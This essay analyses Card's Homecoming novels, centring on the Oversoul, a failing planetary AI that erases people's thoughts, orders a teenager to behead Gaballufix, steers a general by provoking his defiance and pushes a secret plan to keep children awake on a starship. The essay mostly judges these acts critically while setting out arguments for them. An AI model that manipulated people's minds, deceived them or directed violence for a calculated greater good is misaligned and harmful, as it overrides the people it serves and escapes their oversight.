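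However, "never" can't be right as a description of what the Oversoul does. It has interfered with what people on Harmony think for forty million years, as Issib and Nafai discovered when it blocked their own thoughts. A weaker version of Smith's view is easier to defend. The Oversoul limits what people can do, but leaves them responsible for how they treat each other within those limits. Elemak can't think of a way to destroy a continent, but he can still decide whether to hurt his brother. That freedom matters morally, as it would even in a prison.

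Smith mentions a useful comparison, Card's *The Worthing Saga*, in which godlike guardians protect humanity from pain and from the harm that people do to themselves and others. The guardians withdraw their protection when they come to believe that it is compromising human free will. The Oversoul faces a similar moment when it begins to fail. It could let its control lapse and leave the people of Harmony to manage without it. Instead, according to TV Tropes, its main purpose in going to Earth is to find out how to keep control of Harmony.

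Of these explanations, the need for people who can understand the work and be trusted with it accounts for the most, and the Oversoul's decline explains why that need has become urgent. On this reading, the Oversoul asks Nafai because his willing help is worth more to it than anything it could force or trick him into doing. His agreement is still genuine, but the Oversoul has no reason to ask people whose understanding it doesn't need, including nearly everyone on Harmony. The machine Nafai agrees to help repair will go on blocking their thoughts, even though he fought to keep hold of his own.

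## Nafai is told to kill Gaballufix

Gaballufix, who has the Index, is one of the three most influential men in Basilica, along with Volemak and Roptat. He is also Elemak's half-brother through their mother, and the former husband of Nafai's mother, Rasa, with whom he had two daughters. When the Oversoul sends Volemak's sons back to the city, Elemak and Nafai have to bargain with him.

### Gaballufix's plot

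Gaballufix wants to draw Basilica into a war against the Gorayni and to end the women's control of the city. He uses his disguised soldiers for the second aim. Their holograms hide their faces, so nobody can identify them.

Volemak opposes Gaballufix, who plotted to kill Volemak and Roptat and frame Nafai. If the plot had succeeded, it would have rid Gaballufix of both rivals and disgraced Volemak's family.

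Once the family is in the desert, their only reason to go near Gaballufix again is that he has the Index. Without it, they would have to rely on dreams and on whatever Nafai can hear. Nafai therefore kills Gaballufix on an errand from the Oversoul, after Nafai's father has already escaped.

### The killing and the theft of the Index

The brothers first try to buy the Index but fail. Nafai later finds Gaballufix drunk and helpless in the street. In the chapter titled "Murder", the Oversoul tells Nafai to kill him, and Nafai cuts off his head.

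Nafai puts on the dead man's clothes and a holographic costume that makes him look like Gaballufix. In a passage that Smith quotes, Card explains that the clothes are clean because the street slopes downhill and "the blood mostly poured upward out of the neck". Nafai then goes to Zdorab, who takes him for Gaballufix and hands over the Index. Gaballufix had meant to frame Nafai for murder, and had sent out soldiers in disguises much like the one Nafai now wears.

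Zdorab has done nothing wrong. He gives Nafai the Index, the city's most valuable device, because he believes he is obeying his employer, whom Nafai has killed. He would have trouble explaining this if he stayed in Basilica, and Nafai can hardly leave behind a witness who knows where the Index went. So Zdorab goes with the family into the desert, though nobody has asked him whether he wants to serve the Oversoul.

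The deception affects Zdorab's life long afterwards. He is the gay character Smith describes in *The Ships of Earth*, who marries a woman, Shedemei, and has children with her out of duty to the community. Smith adds that he finds deep joy in becoming a father. But he might never have chosen that life, and he is in the desert because Nafai lied to him while in disguise.

### Nephi and Laban

Card took the scene from the Book of Mormon. In 1 Nephi, a prophet named Lehi flees Jerusalem with his family, then sends his sons back for the brass plates, a set of scriptures held by a powerful man named Laban. They try to buy the plates, but Laban takes their property and tries to have them killed. Nephi goes back alone and finds Laban drunk on the ground. The Spirit tells Nephi to kill him. Nephi objects that he has never shed anyone's blood, and the Spirit repeats the command, saying that one man's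 death is better than a whole nation losing its faith. Nephi beheads Laban with Laban's own sword, puts on his clothes, imitates his voice and gets the plates from his servant Zoram. When Zoram finds out and tries to run, Nephi holds on to him and promises him freedom if he comes with them.

Card keeps nearly all of these events, in the same order. The costume is an improvement, since a hologram would fool a servant more believably than borrowed clothes and a good impression. He also changes the stakes. Nephi kills so that his descendants will have the scriptures, whereas Nafai does it to get a device that will help repair a computer, which predicts a catastrophic war if it isn't repaired. A reader who does not share Nephi's religion can still see why preventing that war would matter.

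The more important change is to the one who gives the order. In *The Book of Mormon*, as reproduced in the Joseph Smith Papers, Nephi encourages his brothers by reminding them that God parted the Red Sea and drowned Pharaoh's army, so he can deal with Laban and his fifty men. This makes the killing harder to understand, because a God with that power doesn't need the young Nephi to behead Laban while he is drunk. The Oversoul has a much better reason for asking a human to act, because it can't drown anyone or even pick up the Index.

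But the Oversoul can also malfunction. Some commentators on 1 Nephi have asked whether the spirit that led Nephi was really God's, since the text never quite makes this clear. If it was, a believer can trust its judgment completely. Nafai knows more than Nephi about who is speaking to him, but this knowledge is less reassuring because the voice belongs to a computer that is breaking down.

This weakens some of the usual defences of Nephi when readers apply them to Nafai. Dale G. Renlund, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, admits that no simple explanation of the killing is completely satisfactory. In remarks included in Wheat & Tares' *Religion vs Violence* (2025), he points out that Nephi did not want to kill Laban, did not do it for his own benefit, and was sure that the command came from God. Nafai could be just as sure that his command came from the Oversoul,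 but he still wouldn't know whether the Oversoul was right.

Spencer's *1st Nephi* (2020) discusses readings that treat Nephi's killing of Laban as "an Abrahamic test", in which faith requires obedience even when it seems to suspend ordinary ethics. Someone who believes that God stands above ethics may accept this. It is hard to see why a computer should have the same standing, especially for Nafai, who already knows that humans built it, so the Oversoul's order has to be justified by what the killing will prevent.

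### Whether Nafai could have refused

In its description of the second novel, Little, Brown writes that the Oversoul "caused Nafai, a teenage boy, to commit murder". This could mean that it forced him or persuaded him, but persuasion is much more likely. Nafai is later free to turn down the cloak of the starmaster, and even when the Oversoul gives the travellers muscle memory for archery, they have to draw the bow themselves. Nafai also agonises after the killing over having chosen to do it, which would make little sense if the Oversoul had moved his arm.

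Even so, Nafai would find it hard to refuse. He is fourteen, he is standing over a man who tried to have his father killed, he has recently come to trust the voice telling him to kill him, and he has nobody else to ask.

The Oversoul, whose voice Nafai hears, can also make him lose a thought. If he had begun to wonder whether he could tie Gaballufix up and take the clothes, the Oversoul could have distracted him, and he might never have missed the idea. Nothing in the plot suggests that it did this, but Nafai can't rule it out by thinking harder, because the Oversoul can interfere with his thinking. He had time and his brother's help when he noticed the blocking before, but he has neither in the street.

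### The case for the order

Gaballufix has planned two murders and is trying to start a war, and with his soldiers in the streets, probably no court in Basilica could stop him. If the Oversoul can read his thoughts as it reads Luet's, it also has better evidence against him than a court would, because it would know what he intended to do next. It has already been right about his plot against Volemak.

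The Oversoul would once have made a man like Gaballufix forget his plans for war. Killing him is much worse, but the Oversoul can no longer rely on distraction.

Nothing Wavering's *Take Upon You the Name of Laban* (2013) cites two kinds of killing that the Talmud treats as justifiable: killing a man to prevent him from killing someone else, and handing over a particular named person when outsiders threaten to kill a whole group. The article applies the first to Laban only by analogy, because Nephi was saving his people from perishing spiritually. It fits Gaballufix better, since the deaths he is planning are physical. The second fits him less well, because nobody is threatening to destroy Basilica unless it gives him up, and the Oversoul itself has picked him out.

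*How can I explain Nephi's killing Laban to my nonmember friends?* (1976), published in the Mormon magazine *Ensign*, defends Nephi by comparing him to David, who cut off Goliath's head to protect his nation. It argues that nobody can fairly approve of what David did and be troubled by what Nephi did. Gaballufix endangers a whole city, as Goliath endangered Israel, but he was lying drunk in the street, whereas Goliath had come out armed to fight.

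Anyone defending the order therefore has to explain why Nafai couldn't leave Gaballufix there. The best answer is that Gaballufix would have woken up and found the Index and his librarian gone, and he had soldiers to send after them. The family were travelling with camels and tents, and the Oversoul could no longer count on making pursuers forget what they were doing. If Gaballufix had caught them, he would probably have killed Volemak after all and taken back the Index.

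The Oversoul could add that it was protecting far more people than one family. According to Little, Brown, its overriding command is to "guard the people of Harmony". If that means the population as a whole, the Oversoul can sacrifice one person without breaking its program. When a whole planet is at risk, even a small chance that the Index will save it might seem to outweigh the life of one guilty man.

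### The case against it

This calculation would justify killing almost anyone. If a small chance of saving Harmony outweighs Gaballufix's life, it also outweighs the life of Zdorab, the librarian, and Nafai would have been justified in killing him if the costume had failed. Only Gaballufix's guilt makes his case different. But his guilt is a reason to stop him from hurting people, and he wasn't hurting anyone while he lay in the street. The danger of pursuit would justify hiding him or tying him up before it would justify beheading him.

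Nafai also can't check most of what the calculation depends on. He can confirm that Gaballufix plotted against his father, but neither he nor anyone else alive can confirm that a war will destroy Harmony within a thousand years. He can't know that the Index will lead the family to a working starship, or that anyone on Earth will be able to repair the Oversoul. Gaballufix's death is certain, but it will save people from that war only if all three predictions are correct.

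The killing doesn't save Basilica either. After Gaballufix dies, Rashgallivak, Volemak's former steward, takes over as leader of his soldiers. Hushidh then breaks the bond between Rashgallivak and the men, and riots spread through the city. According to Kirkus, General Moozh captures the city easily. The Oversoul could reply that Gaballufix's own war might have been worse, and that saving Basilica was never its main purpose. But anyone who defends the order as a way to protect the city has to explain why it fell so soon afterward.

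Gaballufix never gets a chance to defend himself. He knows that murder is wrong, and it would be fair to punish him for plotting it. But he has never agreed to the founders' limits on war, and he doesn't know that a computer has been enforcing them. As far as he can tell, a war wagon is a good idea that nobody has had before. The Oversoul used to hide such ideas from people like him. Now that it can't, it has Gaballufix killed without telling him what rule he has broken.

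This is especially worrying because the Oversoul is getting weaker. As more of its blocks fail, more people will be able to plan wars, and it will have fewer harmless ways to stop them. If it is allowed to order a death whenever it can no longer distract people, it will become more dangerous as it breaks down. The founders wanted it to limit how much killing people could do, and choosing targets for assassins would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

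On balance, the case against the order is stronger. The Oversoul had good reason to want Gaballufix stopped and the Index taken, and the order may even have been right if leaving him alive would almost certainly have doomed the family. But Nafai had to trust a failing computer about that danger, and Gaballufix could not have fought back if Nafai had tried something less drastic first.

### Nafai's guilt

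Nafai never fully forgives himself. In 1 Nephi 4, Nephi shrinks from the killing beforehand but expresses no remorse afterwards, so Card added the lasting guilt. One Mormon reader wanted similar remorse from Nephi, and in Times and Seasons' *Reading Nephi* (2015) accuses him of rationalising a "murderous tragedy" at the start of his career as a teacher and ruler. Nafai also goes on to lead his people, but he does not talk himself into feeling innocent.

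His guilt fits a pattern in Card's fiction that Smith calls "moral sacrifice", in which a hero gives up his innocence for other people's sake and has to live with what he has done. In *Ender's Game*, adults manipulate a boy into wiping out an alien species, and he carries the guilt for life. Lanik Mueller, the hero of Card's *Treason*, kills a nation of powerful and evil people and hears the earth's screams for the rest of his life. Nafai falls between them. Unlike Ender, he knows that he is killing, but he does it on someone else's instructions. Moral sacrifice explains why readers sympathise with him. It is less useful for judging the Oversoul's order, because it draws attention to the harm done to Nafai, which was less than the harm done to Gaballufix.

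The experience may also have changed what Nafai is willing to do. In *Earthfall*, he refuses to kill his brother Elemak, even though Elemak is at least as dangerous to the family as Gaballufix was and Nafai by then has the powers of the starmaster's cloak. Kirkus calls Elemak "murderous" and blames Nafai's refusal for problems during and after the voyage.

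## Moozh and Elemak resist the Oversoul

When Nafai leaves Basilica in Gaballufix's clothes, a guard named Smelost lets him through the gate even though the city's computer has identified him. Smelost then has to flee, and Rasa sends him to the Gorayni with a letter. He ends up in the tent of their best general, Moozh, who has spent his career defying what he takes to be God.

Moozh and Elemak both resist the Oversoul but end up doing what it wants. Moozh fights its influence on his mind without knowing what it is. Elemak, Nafai's eldest brother, knows that it is a computer and sees no reason to obey one.

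### How Moozh notices the blocks

In *La llamada de la Tierra* (Card, 1994), the Spanish translation of *The Call of Earth*, Moozh has good reason to hate the empire he serves. His people, the Sotchitsiya, once governed themselves through an elected council. They surrendered to the Gorayni on terms that Moozh's great-grandfather negotiated, and over fifty years the Gorayni took away the self-rule they had promised. When some of the Sotchitsiya rebelled, the Gorayni beat them in three days and spent a year hunting down the survivors. They also banned the language, and each time a child spoke it, they cut a centimetre off the parents' tongues. Moozh still knows the language, and he daydreams about leading the Gorayni army to its destruction, or cutting the Imperator's throat and taking his place.

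As a young recruit, Moozh could train with an axe and feel nothing unusual. But when he pictured himself as an officer leading armies, he felt stupid and heavy, and the picture slipped away. He concluded that God knew about his hatred and was protecting the Imperator. In the novel, Moozh believes in God and even accepts that the Imperator is God in human form, but he intends to beat them both. Little, Brown's description of him as a man who believes in no gods doesn't match this.

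Whenever Moozh feels an idea slipping away, he writes it down, memorises it, or turns it into a poem in his own language. He also takes the feeling as a sign that the idea is worth having, because he believes God wants him to forget it. He won his first great success this way. Pirates had killed the other officers in his regiment, and he thought of taking command and charging their flank. When his mind clouded over, he took it as a sign that the plan was good and charged. The pirates ran, and the Imperator rubbed camel-milk butter into his hair and declared him a hero.

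The Oversoul's blocking works badly on people who can feel it, as Moozh can. The Oversoul has spent forty million years working out which ideas win wars, so every time it tries to hide one from him, it alerts him to that idea.

Unlike Nafai and Issib, who pushed against the blocks to find out what was causing them, Moozh never investigates, because he already has an explanation that fits everything he has felt. His explanation is wrong, since the Oversoul tries to stop anyone from planning large wars and nothing suggests that it cares about the Imperator. Moozh might have discovered this by asking loyal Gorayni officers whether they felt the same fog, but he could hardly do that.

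### The march on Basilica

Moozh's army has chariots with blades that spin on the wheel hubs, even though the Oversoul has kept people on the planet from building carts. According to the library catalogue WorldCat, he won control of his army with forbidden technology. He takes Basilica without it, however, because chariots are no use in the mountains. He plans to bring one at most, for his triumphal entry.

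Smelost's news is more useful to Moozh, who gives him drugged beer and learns that the leaders of Basilica's two main parties are dead and that mercenaries are roaming the streets. A small force could cross the mountains and reach the city in two days. From its heights Moozh could watch the whole coast, and since nobody would know how few men he had, the cities of the plain might surrender one after another without a battle.

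Then he forgets all of it. His lieutenant, Plod, comes back into the tent and asks about the Basilican soldier, and Moozh hides the fact that he has no idea whom Plod means. He sees Plod glance at an empty chair, dimly remembers that someone sat in it, and realises that God has been at work. So he asks Plod for his view of the situation, has him take notes, and studies the map until the plan comes back. Plod thinks they are discussing the general's idea and supplies the missing reasons. When Plod mentions the mercenaries, Moozh is baffled, because he has forgotten them too.

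The Oversoul has erased the plan from Moozh's memory, but it has left the map on the table and has not altered Plod's memory.

Plod objects that the Imperator has forbidden any attack until the storm season ends, and admits that he has reported one of Moozh's dreams to the intercessor, the priest who watches the camp for the Imperator. Although Plod has helped him, Moozh kills both Plod and the intercessor with Smelost's sword. He then persuades Smelost to take the blame and die for it by telling him that this is the only way to save Basilica.

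Moozh sets out with a thousand men and food for three days. Near the city they light fires all over the desert to look like the vanguard of a hundred thousand. Basilica is already in flames, because Hushidh has broken Rashgallivak's hold over his soldiers and they are rioting. Moozh can therefore enter as the man who restores order, and he gradually takes control.

### How the Oversoul uses him

The Oversoul wanted Basilica to fall, so that the people most receptive to it would scatter and have children elsewhere. On the night Gaballufix died, Rasa told Luet that the Oversoul cared about the whole world and might find the ruin of one city useful, in which case she and the Oversoul were enemies. The same night she sent Smelost to the Gorayni. Luet thought this was a mistake and tried to get a dream that would settle the question, but she lay awake worrying, and when she finally slept she dreamed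 about something else. The Oversoul may have had nothing to say about Smelost, or it may have kept quiet because Rasa's mistake suited it.

By then the Oversoul had learned how to handle Moozh. He insisted on doing whatever it tried to make him forget, so it tried to make him forget the things it wanted him to do.

The Oversoul had probably used the trick on Moozh many years earlier, when a dirty, naked woman came up and called him by name. Everyone around him assumed that such women belonged to God. When Moozh thought of sleeping with her, he felt the familiar fog, so he went ahead. He bathed her, dressed her in fine clothes, kept her for two months and laughed at God. Three years later she came back for another month. She was a holy woman known as Thirsty, who heard the Oversoul's commands clearly and followed them. Her daughters by Moozh were Hushidh and Luet.

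After capturing Basilica, Moozh offers to make Nafai its overseer, but Nafai refuses and, according to Kirkus, urges him to join the expedition to Earth instead. Moozh also decides to marry Hushidh, which would tie him to the city. Thirsty arrives and stops the wedding because Hushidh is Moozh's daughter. According to Kirkus, Moozh can then no longer deny that he has "always served the Oversoul".

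Thirsty had a worse time than Moozh, who had been doing more or less as he liked. She obeyed all of the Oversoul's commands but raged at their unfairness. She gave up her daughters to Rasa. The Oversoul then left her alone for years, long enough for her to marry and raise another family, before ordering her back to Basilica to break the news.

After the wedding fails, an escort takes Nafai's party out of the city with the women and supplies they came for. Moozh then conquers the Gorayni. He later dies during an invasion, and Basilica falls. *Book 16* (2010), a reader's review of the novel, describes how Basilica's people then spread across Harmony, taking their knowledge and their openness to the Oversoul with them.

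### Whether his resistance meant anything

Someone who always does the opposite of what he is told is as easy to direct as someone who always obeys. To be independent of the Oversoul, Moozh would have had to judge each idea on its merits, and sometimes drop one even though God seemed to be hiding it. In the tent he can barely do this, since he decides to carry out the plan before he has worked out again why it is a good one.

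Still, "always served" is too strong. The trick works only on a man known to resist, so the Oversoul must first have really tried to stop Moozh and failed. The charge against the pirates may have been one of those failures. The chariots are even harder to explain as part of a plan, because the founders built the Oversoul to prevent such things.

The Oversoul also seems too uncertain to have arranged everything in advance. In the novel's prologue, it is deeply troubled at having led Nafai to kill, and it wonders whether age has spoiled its judgement. It wants the Keeper's advice before it acts, but it can reach the Keeper only by acting, so it decides to do nothing, then decides that it must do something, and finally tells itself to wait. It is more likely to be using events as they come, including its own failures.

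Moozh helped the Oversoul without serving it. He wanted to bring down the Gorayni empire, and he did. The same wars scattered the Basilicans, as the Oversoul wanted. The Oversoul's use of him does not excuse what he did along the way. He chose to kill Plod, and he used Smelost much as the Oversoul used Moozh, by finding out what the man cared about and building a plan on it, although Smelost knew that he was going to die.

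At the wedding, Moozh loses confidence in his own account of his life. He had thought of his victories as victories over God, and some of them probably were, but he can no longer tell which.

### Elemak's grievances

Early in the same novel, Elemak lies in the shade of a rock near his father's camp and thinks about what he has lost because of the Oversoul. Gaballufix has taken the family's fortune. Elemak can't go home, because Nafai has killed Gaballufix, and even if he could, he would be poor. He had been courting Eiadh, one of Rasa's nieces, and now has nothing to offer her.

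Elemak would have understood leaving Basilica if the family had taken their money to another city and started again. He reasons that the value of their rare-plant business lies in what he and his father know about plants, which they could have taken anywhere. Instead they are sitting in a poor desert valley, listening to baboons and waiting for instructions. His criticism is sensible, and nobody in the camp answers it.

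Elemak isn't impressed by the prophecy of war either. Harmony has lasted forty million years without a war destroying it, so he doesn't see why the Oversoul treats a coming war between two empires as an event of cosmic importance. He doesn't realize that Harmony may have lasted so long because of the Oversoul. He could hardly be expected to, since the Oversoul's blocks worked by keeping people from noticing both the danger and the blocks themselves.

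Elemak also worries about his rank. As the eldest son, he expects to lead the family after Volemak. But Volemak now talks about a new society without classes, in which Zdorab, until recently a servant, will be the equal of his own sons. Elemak suspects that Volemak will one day try to hand his authority to Nafai, because Nafai gets on so well with the Oversoul. He is right to worry, although in the end the Oversoul, not Volemak, promotes Nafai over him.

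Everyone on the journey depends on Elemak's experience. In the opening of *The Ships of Earth*, excerpted at Barnes & Noble, Shedemei thinks he alone has the skill to survive in the desert. He tells Rasa that they are slow and heavily loaded, with few men who can fight, and that robbers pray for groups like theirs. He is rude about it, but he is trying to keep people alive on a journey he never wanted to make.

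Elemak does not hear the Oversoul's voice as Nafai does, but he seems to receive one message from it. Asleep by a rock, he has an unusually vivid dream in which the men of the family come out of a great house, each with a wife, and there are children everywhere. He recognises Eiadh, so he assumes he has dreamed about what he wants. He tells the others about it mainly for the fun of pretending to have a vision, like Nafai. Then Issib, who has little hope of marrying, asks whether he had a wife in the dream too. Elemak says yes, and despises himself for raising his brother's hopes.

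Volemak takes Elemak's dream as a command and sends his sons back to Basilica to find wives. So the vision Elemak pretends to have is probably real. Moozh's defiance and Elemak's mockery are both useful to the Oversoul.

Elemak's doubts about the dream were reasonable. Volemak points out that the women Elemak recognised all have ties to Rasa, which he takes as proof that the Oversoul sent the dream. But Elemak was courting one of them, and Rasa had been his father's wife for years, so he could have dreamed about them without the Oversoul.

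### His violence

In the same chapter, Elemak decides that he will lead the family when his father, Volemak, dies, and that anyone who opposes him will die too. He has already tried once to give Nafai a beating. All he learned from it was to stay away from Issib's chair next time, because the Oversoul could interfere through it. When Volemak wants Nafai to go back to Basilica with his brothers, Elemak warns that this would be asking for Nafai to be killed. In the silence that follows, he hears his own words again, and then he agrees to take Nafai.

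This happens before the long desert crossing, so the hardships of the journey can't explain why Elemak wants to kill Nafai. Killing him would only remove a rival, not give Elemak back his money or his house. Elemak never gives up the idea, though he has no wish to kill the rest of the company.

Elemak's objections to the journey would be just as good if he were a gentle man. Mebbekew and Obring, the husband of Rasa's daughter Kokor, also want to return to civilisation, according to Publishers Weekly. Shedemei resents having to come at least as much as Elemak does, but she does no more than wish saddle sores on Kokor. Because the loudest opponent of the journey is also a would-be murderer, his family can treat his refusal as another sign of bad character. They have good reason not to let him near Nafai with a weapon, but that doesn't explain why he has to go to Earth.

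The Oversoul was also right not to trust Elemak as starmaster, since he planned to kill anyone who challenged him. But that only justifies refusing to make him captain, not making him a passenger after he had asked not to be one.

### The cloak of the starmaster

For years neither Elemak nor Nafai can settle the dispute. Elemak is stronger and knows how to live in the desert, while Nafai has the Oversoul's guidance but can't make his opponents hear it. Volemak's authority keeps the two groups from open war, although Publishers Weekly notes that occasional violence leaves emotional scars. To keep the others going, Nafai has to persuade them or rely on his father.

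This changes at Vusadka, when the Oversoul offers Nafai the cloak of the starmaster and he accepts. The cloak marks him as the ship's commander, and Kirkus describes him as "invested with great powers". It strengthens his connection to the Oversoul, which he needs for his work on the ship. It also heals his injuries, which matters more to Elemak because anyone who wants to kill Nafai now has to do more damage than the cloak can repair.

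Before Nafai has the cloak, Elemak can lose every argument and still be the most dangerous man in the camp. With it, Nafai no longer needs to persuade him. Fighting breaks out again on the voyage, and Publishers Weekly credits the truce to Nafai's powers and the obvious futility of rebelling in deep space. Elemak stops because he can't win, but he is no more convinced than he was in the desert.

Force was part of the quarrel long before Nafai had the cloak. Elemak had threatened and hit people, and the Oversoul had protected Nafai through Issib's chair. Nafai's use of the cloak to protect himself is easy to defend, since his brother Elemak keeps planning to murder him and Nafai does not use his new powers to kill Elemak.

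The cloak protects the Oversoul's plan as well as Nafai's life. According to the publisher's description of *Earthfall* at Barnes & Noble, Nafai wears it "by the Oversoul's command". Neither his father nor the other travellers gave him this power. Elemak sees his younger brother ruling him with the backing of a machine that Elemak never agreed to obey. The cloak should convince him that the Oversoul is real and can do remarkable things, but he has never denied that it exists. The cloak can't prove that the war the Oversoul predicts will come, or that Elemak has a duty to prevent it, so he could accept everything about the cloak and still want to go home.

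### What choice the unwilling travellers had

On the road from Basilica, Rasa tells Shedemei that everyone else "made choices that got them into this". Elemak, Mebbekew and Rasa's two daughters are there because of decisions that Rasa calls stupid and vile. Most of the rest have marriage contracts with someone who is going.

These are odd choices to hold people to. Kokor came home one night, found her husband Obring in bed with her sister Sevet, and punched Sevet in the throat, destroying her singing voice. Basilica might well have punished Kokor for this terrible act, but neither sister was deciding whether to emigrate to another planet. Nor did anyone who signed a one-year marriage contract agree to spend the rest of their life on Earth. Their choices were real, but they had no idea they were choosing the journey, so they had not consented to it.

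Hachette describes most of the family as making the journey "grudgingly". On the first stage, Shedemei has the best chance of leaving. She thinks she could be back in Basilica before nightfall, and she expects to be let in because she isn't related to the others, which suggests that they might be turned away. Elemak could survive the trip back, but he would arrive penniless in a city where people connect his family with the murder of Gaballufix. Kokor and Obring would have to cross the desert without the only person who knows how.

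Leaving becomes harder as time passes. The travellers replace Basilica's yearly marriage contracts with lifelong marriages, so a woman with a bad husband can no longer wait for the contract to run out. Men also take over most of the authority. By the time the family reaches Vusadka, anyone who wants to go back has to cross a huge distance with small children or leave them behind, and Basilica no longer exists.

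The Oversoul hardly needs to block anyone's thoughts of escape under these conditions. Elemak can think about going home as often as he likes, but he would find that Basilica had fallen as part of the Oversoul's plan.

The best defence of the Oversoul is that it probably saved the unwilling travellers' lives, since Basilica did fall and some of them might have died there. The Oversoul also needed enough couples to start a colony, and the whole party needed Elemak in the desert. The danger to the city justified getting everyone out, but not keeping them from settling elsewhere on Harmony with enough money to start a business, as Elemak had wanted to do from the beginning.

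## Luet refuses a secret plan for the children

When *Earthfall* opens, the travellers have almost finished repairing the starship that will take them to Earth. They expect to spend the voyage in suspended animation. The Oversoul wants Nafai and Luet to secretly stay awake and raise about a dozen of the older children while everyone else sleeps. Nafai refuses, so the Oversoul tries to get Luet to persuade him.

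Luet and the Oversoul argue at the end of the first chapter, "Quarreling with God". The copy on Macmillan's site leaves out nearly all of the Oversoul's lines, so Luet seems to be shouting at no one. Barnes & Noble's copy keeps several of the most important lines, though it runs one of them into the narration.

### Ten years awake

Luet dreads sleeping for a hundred years, but when she argues about the plan she says the voyage will last ten. Both figures could be right if the ship travels at close to the speed of light, since far less time would pass on board than on Harmony. The plan only makes sense with the shorter figure. After ten years awake, a girl of eight would be eighteen. Luet gives the example of Dza, Hushidh and Issib's daughter, who she imagines will by then have married Padarok, the seventeen-year-old son of Shedemei and Zdorab.

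Nafai and Luet would spend those years teaching the children what they needed to know to build a colony, and the children would arrive big enough to do adult work. The sons and daughters of Elemak, Mebbekew and their friends would sleep beside their parents and reach Earth no older than when they left Harmony.

The plan has practical advantages for starting a colony. Without it, sixteen adults will land on an unknown planet with a crowd of small children to feed. Teaching the children to farm does not require secrecy, and the Oversoul could have proposed the training openly as a school on board the ship. But then Elemak would have wanted places for his own sons, and Nafai would have gained no advantage over him.

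### Four men and eight boys

The Oversoul tells Luet that it is determined to save her and her husband, Nafai, and calls its reasoning "elementary mathematics". It is certain that the community will divide. On one side it counts four strong men and their eight sons: Elemak and his four, Mebbekew and his one, Obring and his two, and Vas, the husband of Rasa's daughter Sevet, and his one. On the other side it counts Nafai and his four sons, Issib's three, and the two boys Volemak and Rasa have had since leaving Basilica.

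Nafai therefore has nine boys, or ten if Padarok joins him, to Elemak's eight. Elemak has the advantage in men. The Oversoul finally counts four "strong and brutal" men against one who is neither, leaving out Volemak, who is old, Issib, who can't fight, and Zdorab. It also leaves out the women and girls, though the plan includes girls such as Dza.

The Oversoul isn't consistent about when the danger will come. It first asks Luet to imagine Nafai as an old man, when Elemak has taught his sons to hate Nafai's family. Then it says that Elemak will strike soon, before any of the children are old enough to matter. The plan suits the first danger much better than the second. A child of eight would need most of the ten years to be able to face Elemak, so the plan depends on Elemak staying asleep until then.

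### Luet's answer

Luet starts by saying that the starmaster's cloak will protect Nafai and that he will protect the rest of them. She thinks the Oversoul's numbers will matter only if Nafai fails to hold everyone together. She has some reason for hope, because Elemak and Mebbekew have been fairly cooperative since Nafai got the cloak, and nobody has died or been seriously hurt during the journey. But Hushidh, who is on Nafai's side, thinks that Elemak is the natural leader and that Nafai isn't always sure what to do with his authority. The Oversoul says it knows that Elemak is only biding his time.

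Luet's main objection is that the plan would cause the split it is meant to prevent. She acts out the arrival on Earth, saying "oops" each time the waking parents discover something else that she and Nafai have done. They would first wrong their own friends, because the children they kept awake would belong to Volemak and Rasa, to Hushidh and Issib, and to Shedemei and Zdorab, who would miss their only son's whole childhood. The parents on Elemak's side would be furious that their own children had received no training and were still too small to help. Nafai would have a dozen young supporters but almost no friends among the adults.

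She also thinks everyone would blame her and Nafai more than the Oversoul. People would say it was "just a computer" and couldn't have known how human beings would feel, whereas she and Nafai did know and should have refused. Luet has a good point about responsibility, because the Oversoul can propose taking the children but needs a person to do it. That person can't claim she didn't understand how a mother would feel if she put her eight-year-old daughter to bed and woke to find her a married woman.

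The Oversoul may understand resentment, since it has watched human families for forty million years and seen far more of it than Luet has. It may just think that resentment matters less than survival. In the novel's prologue, which a reader has posted in Romanian on Goodreads, the Oversoul copies itself into the ship's computers and gives the copy its own tasks. The copy must run the ship, seek the Keeper's help and go back to repair the original. On the way, it will try to keep the crew alive and, as far as possible, settle people on Earth again. None of these tasks requires the crew to be on speaking terms.

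Luet comes closer to this explanation later in the quarrel, when she accuses the Oversoul of taking such a long view that it hardly notices how it ruins the lives of "little mayflies like us". By then she has refused twice, shouted loudly enough to bring her daughter Chveya to the door, and told the girl that she was talking to herself in a dream. She asks the Oversoul why it didn't warn her that Chveya was listening and whether it means to use Chveya next, then tells it to leave her children alone.

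### Hushidh stops trusting the Oversoul

Hushidh has already noticed that the cord of light between her and Luet, which has always been the one certainty in her life, has almost gone. She sees this while resting outside the ship, as Luet carries lunch to the people working inside. Luet still has her ties to Nafai and her children, but she has lost nearly all the others, including her old sense of duty to the women.

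Hushidh asks Nafai about it. He shrugs and says that he doesn't always notice things, which convinces her that he has noticed. She confronts her sister Luet, who is horrified to learn that the tie has weakened and begs her to mend it. Hushidh can't, because she has no power to make people close again. She was able to turn Rashgallivak's soldiers against him only because they had never much wanted to follow him. Luet insists that nothing is going to happen, so there is nothing to discuss.

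Hushidh works out from this that the Oversoul has told Luet to do something she doesn't want to do. Hushidh doesn't know what it is, but she thinks of the Oversoul as an enemy for the first time, and finds that "mere suspicion had dissolved" her loyalty to it. She demands an answer and hears nothing. She decides that if the plan turns out to be terrible, she will stop it.

She has just remembered how easily Rashgallivak lost his men, and her own tie to the Oversoul proves weaker than theirs to him, since nobody had to say anything against the Oversoul. Its breeding programme had made her sensitive to it, but not loyal. She had put up with its control over her life as long as she believed it meant well by her and her sister.

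Part of her anger is hurt pride, because the Oversoul has chosen Luet for something and left her out. But it had an obvious reason to do so, since her daughter Dza is one of the children it would want. The Oversoul may also have answered her without getting through, because she has never heard it as easily as Luet does. Still, she has guessed correctly where the trouble comes from and that Luet doesn't want to obey.

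What Hushidh saw weakens Luet's resistance more than anything the Oversoul tells her. Lying in bed after the quarrel, Luet reasons that if she has already cut herself off from the others, she must already intend, somewhere in her heart, to carry out the plan. She thinks she might as well give in, do it consciously, and spend the rest of her life deserving their hatred.

This is poor reasoning. Keeping the secret would come between Luet and her sister even if Luet never meant to act on it. If she does intend to act, she can't be sure the intention is her own and not the Oversoul's. She refused the plan for good reasons, and nothing she learned from Hushidh answered them.

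### Two secret plans

Luet and Nafai do go ahead. Whaley writes in *Book 18* (2010), a reader's review of the novel, that they keep many of the children awake and train them to stand against Elemak. Nolan says in a 2019 Goodreads review that Nafai and "his associates" program the computer to wake a chosen group soon after the voyage begins.

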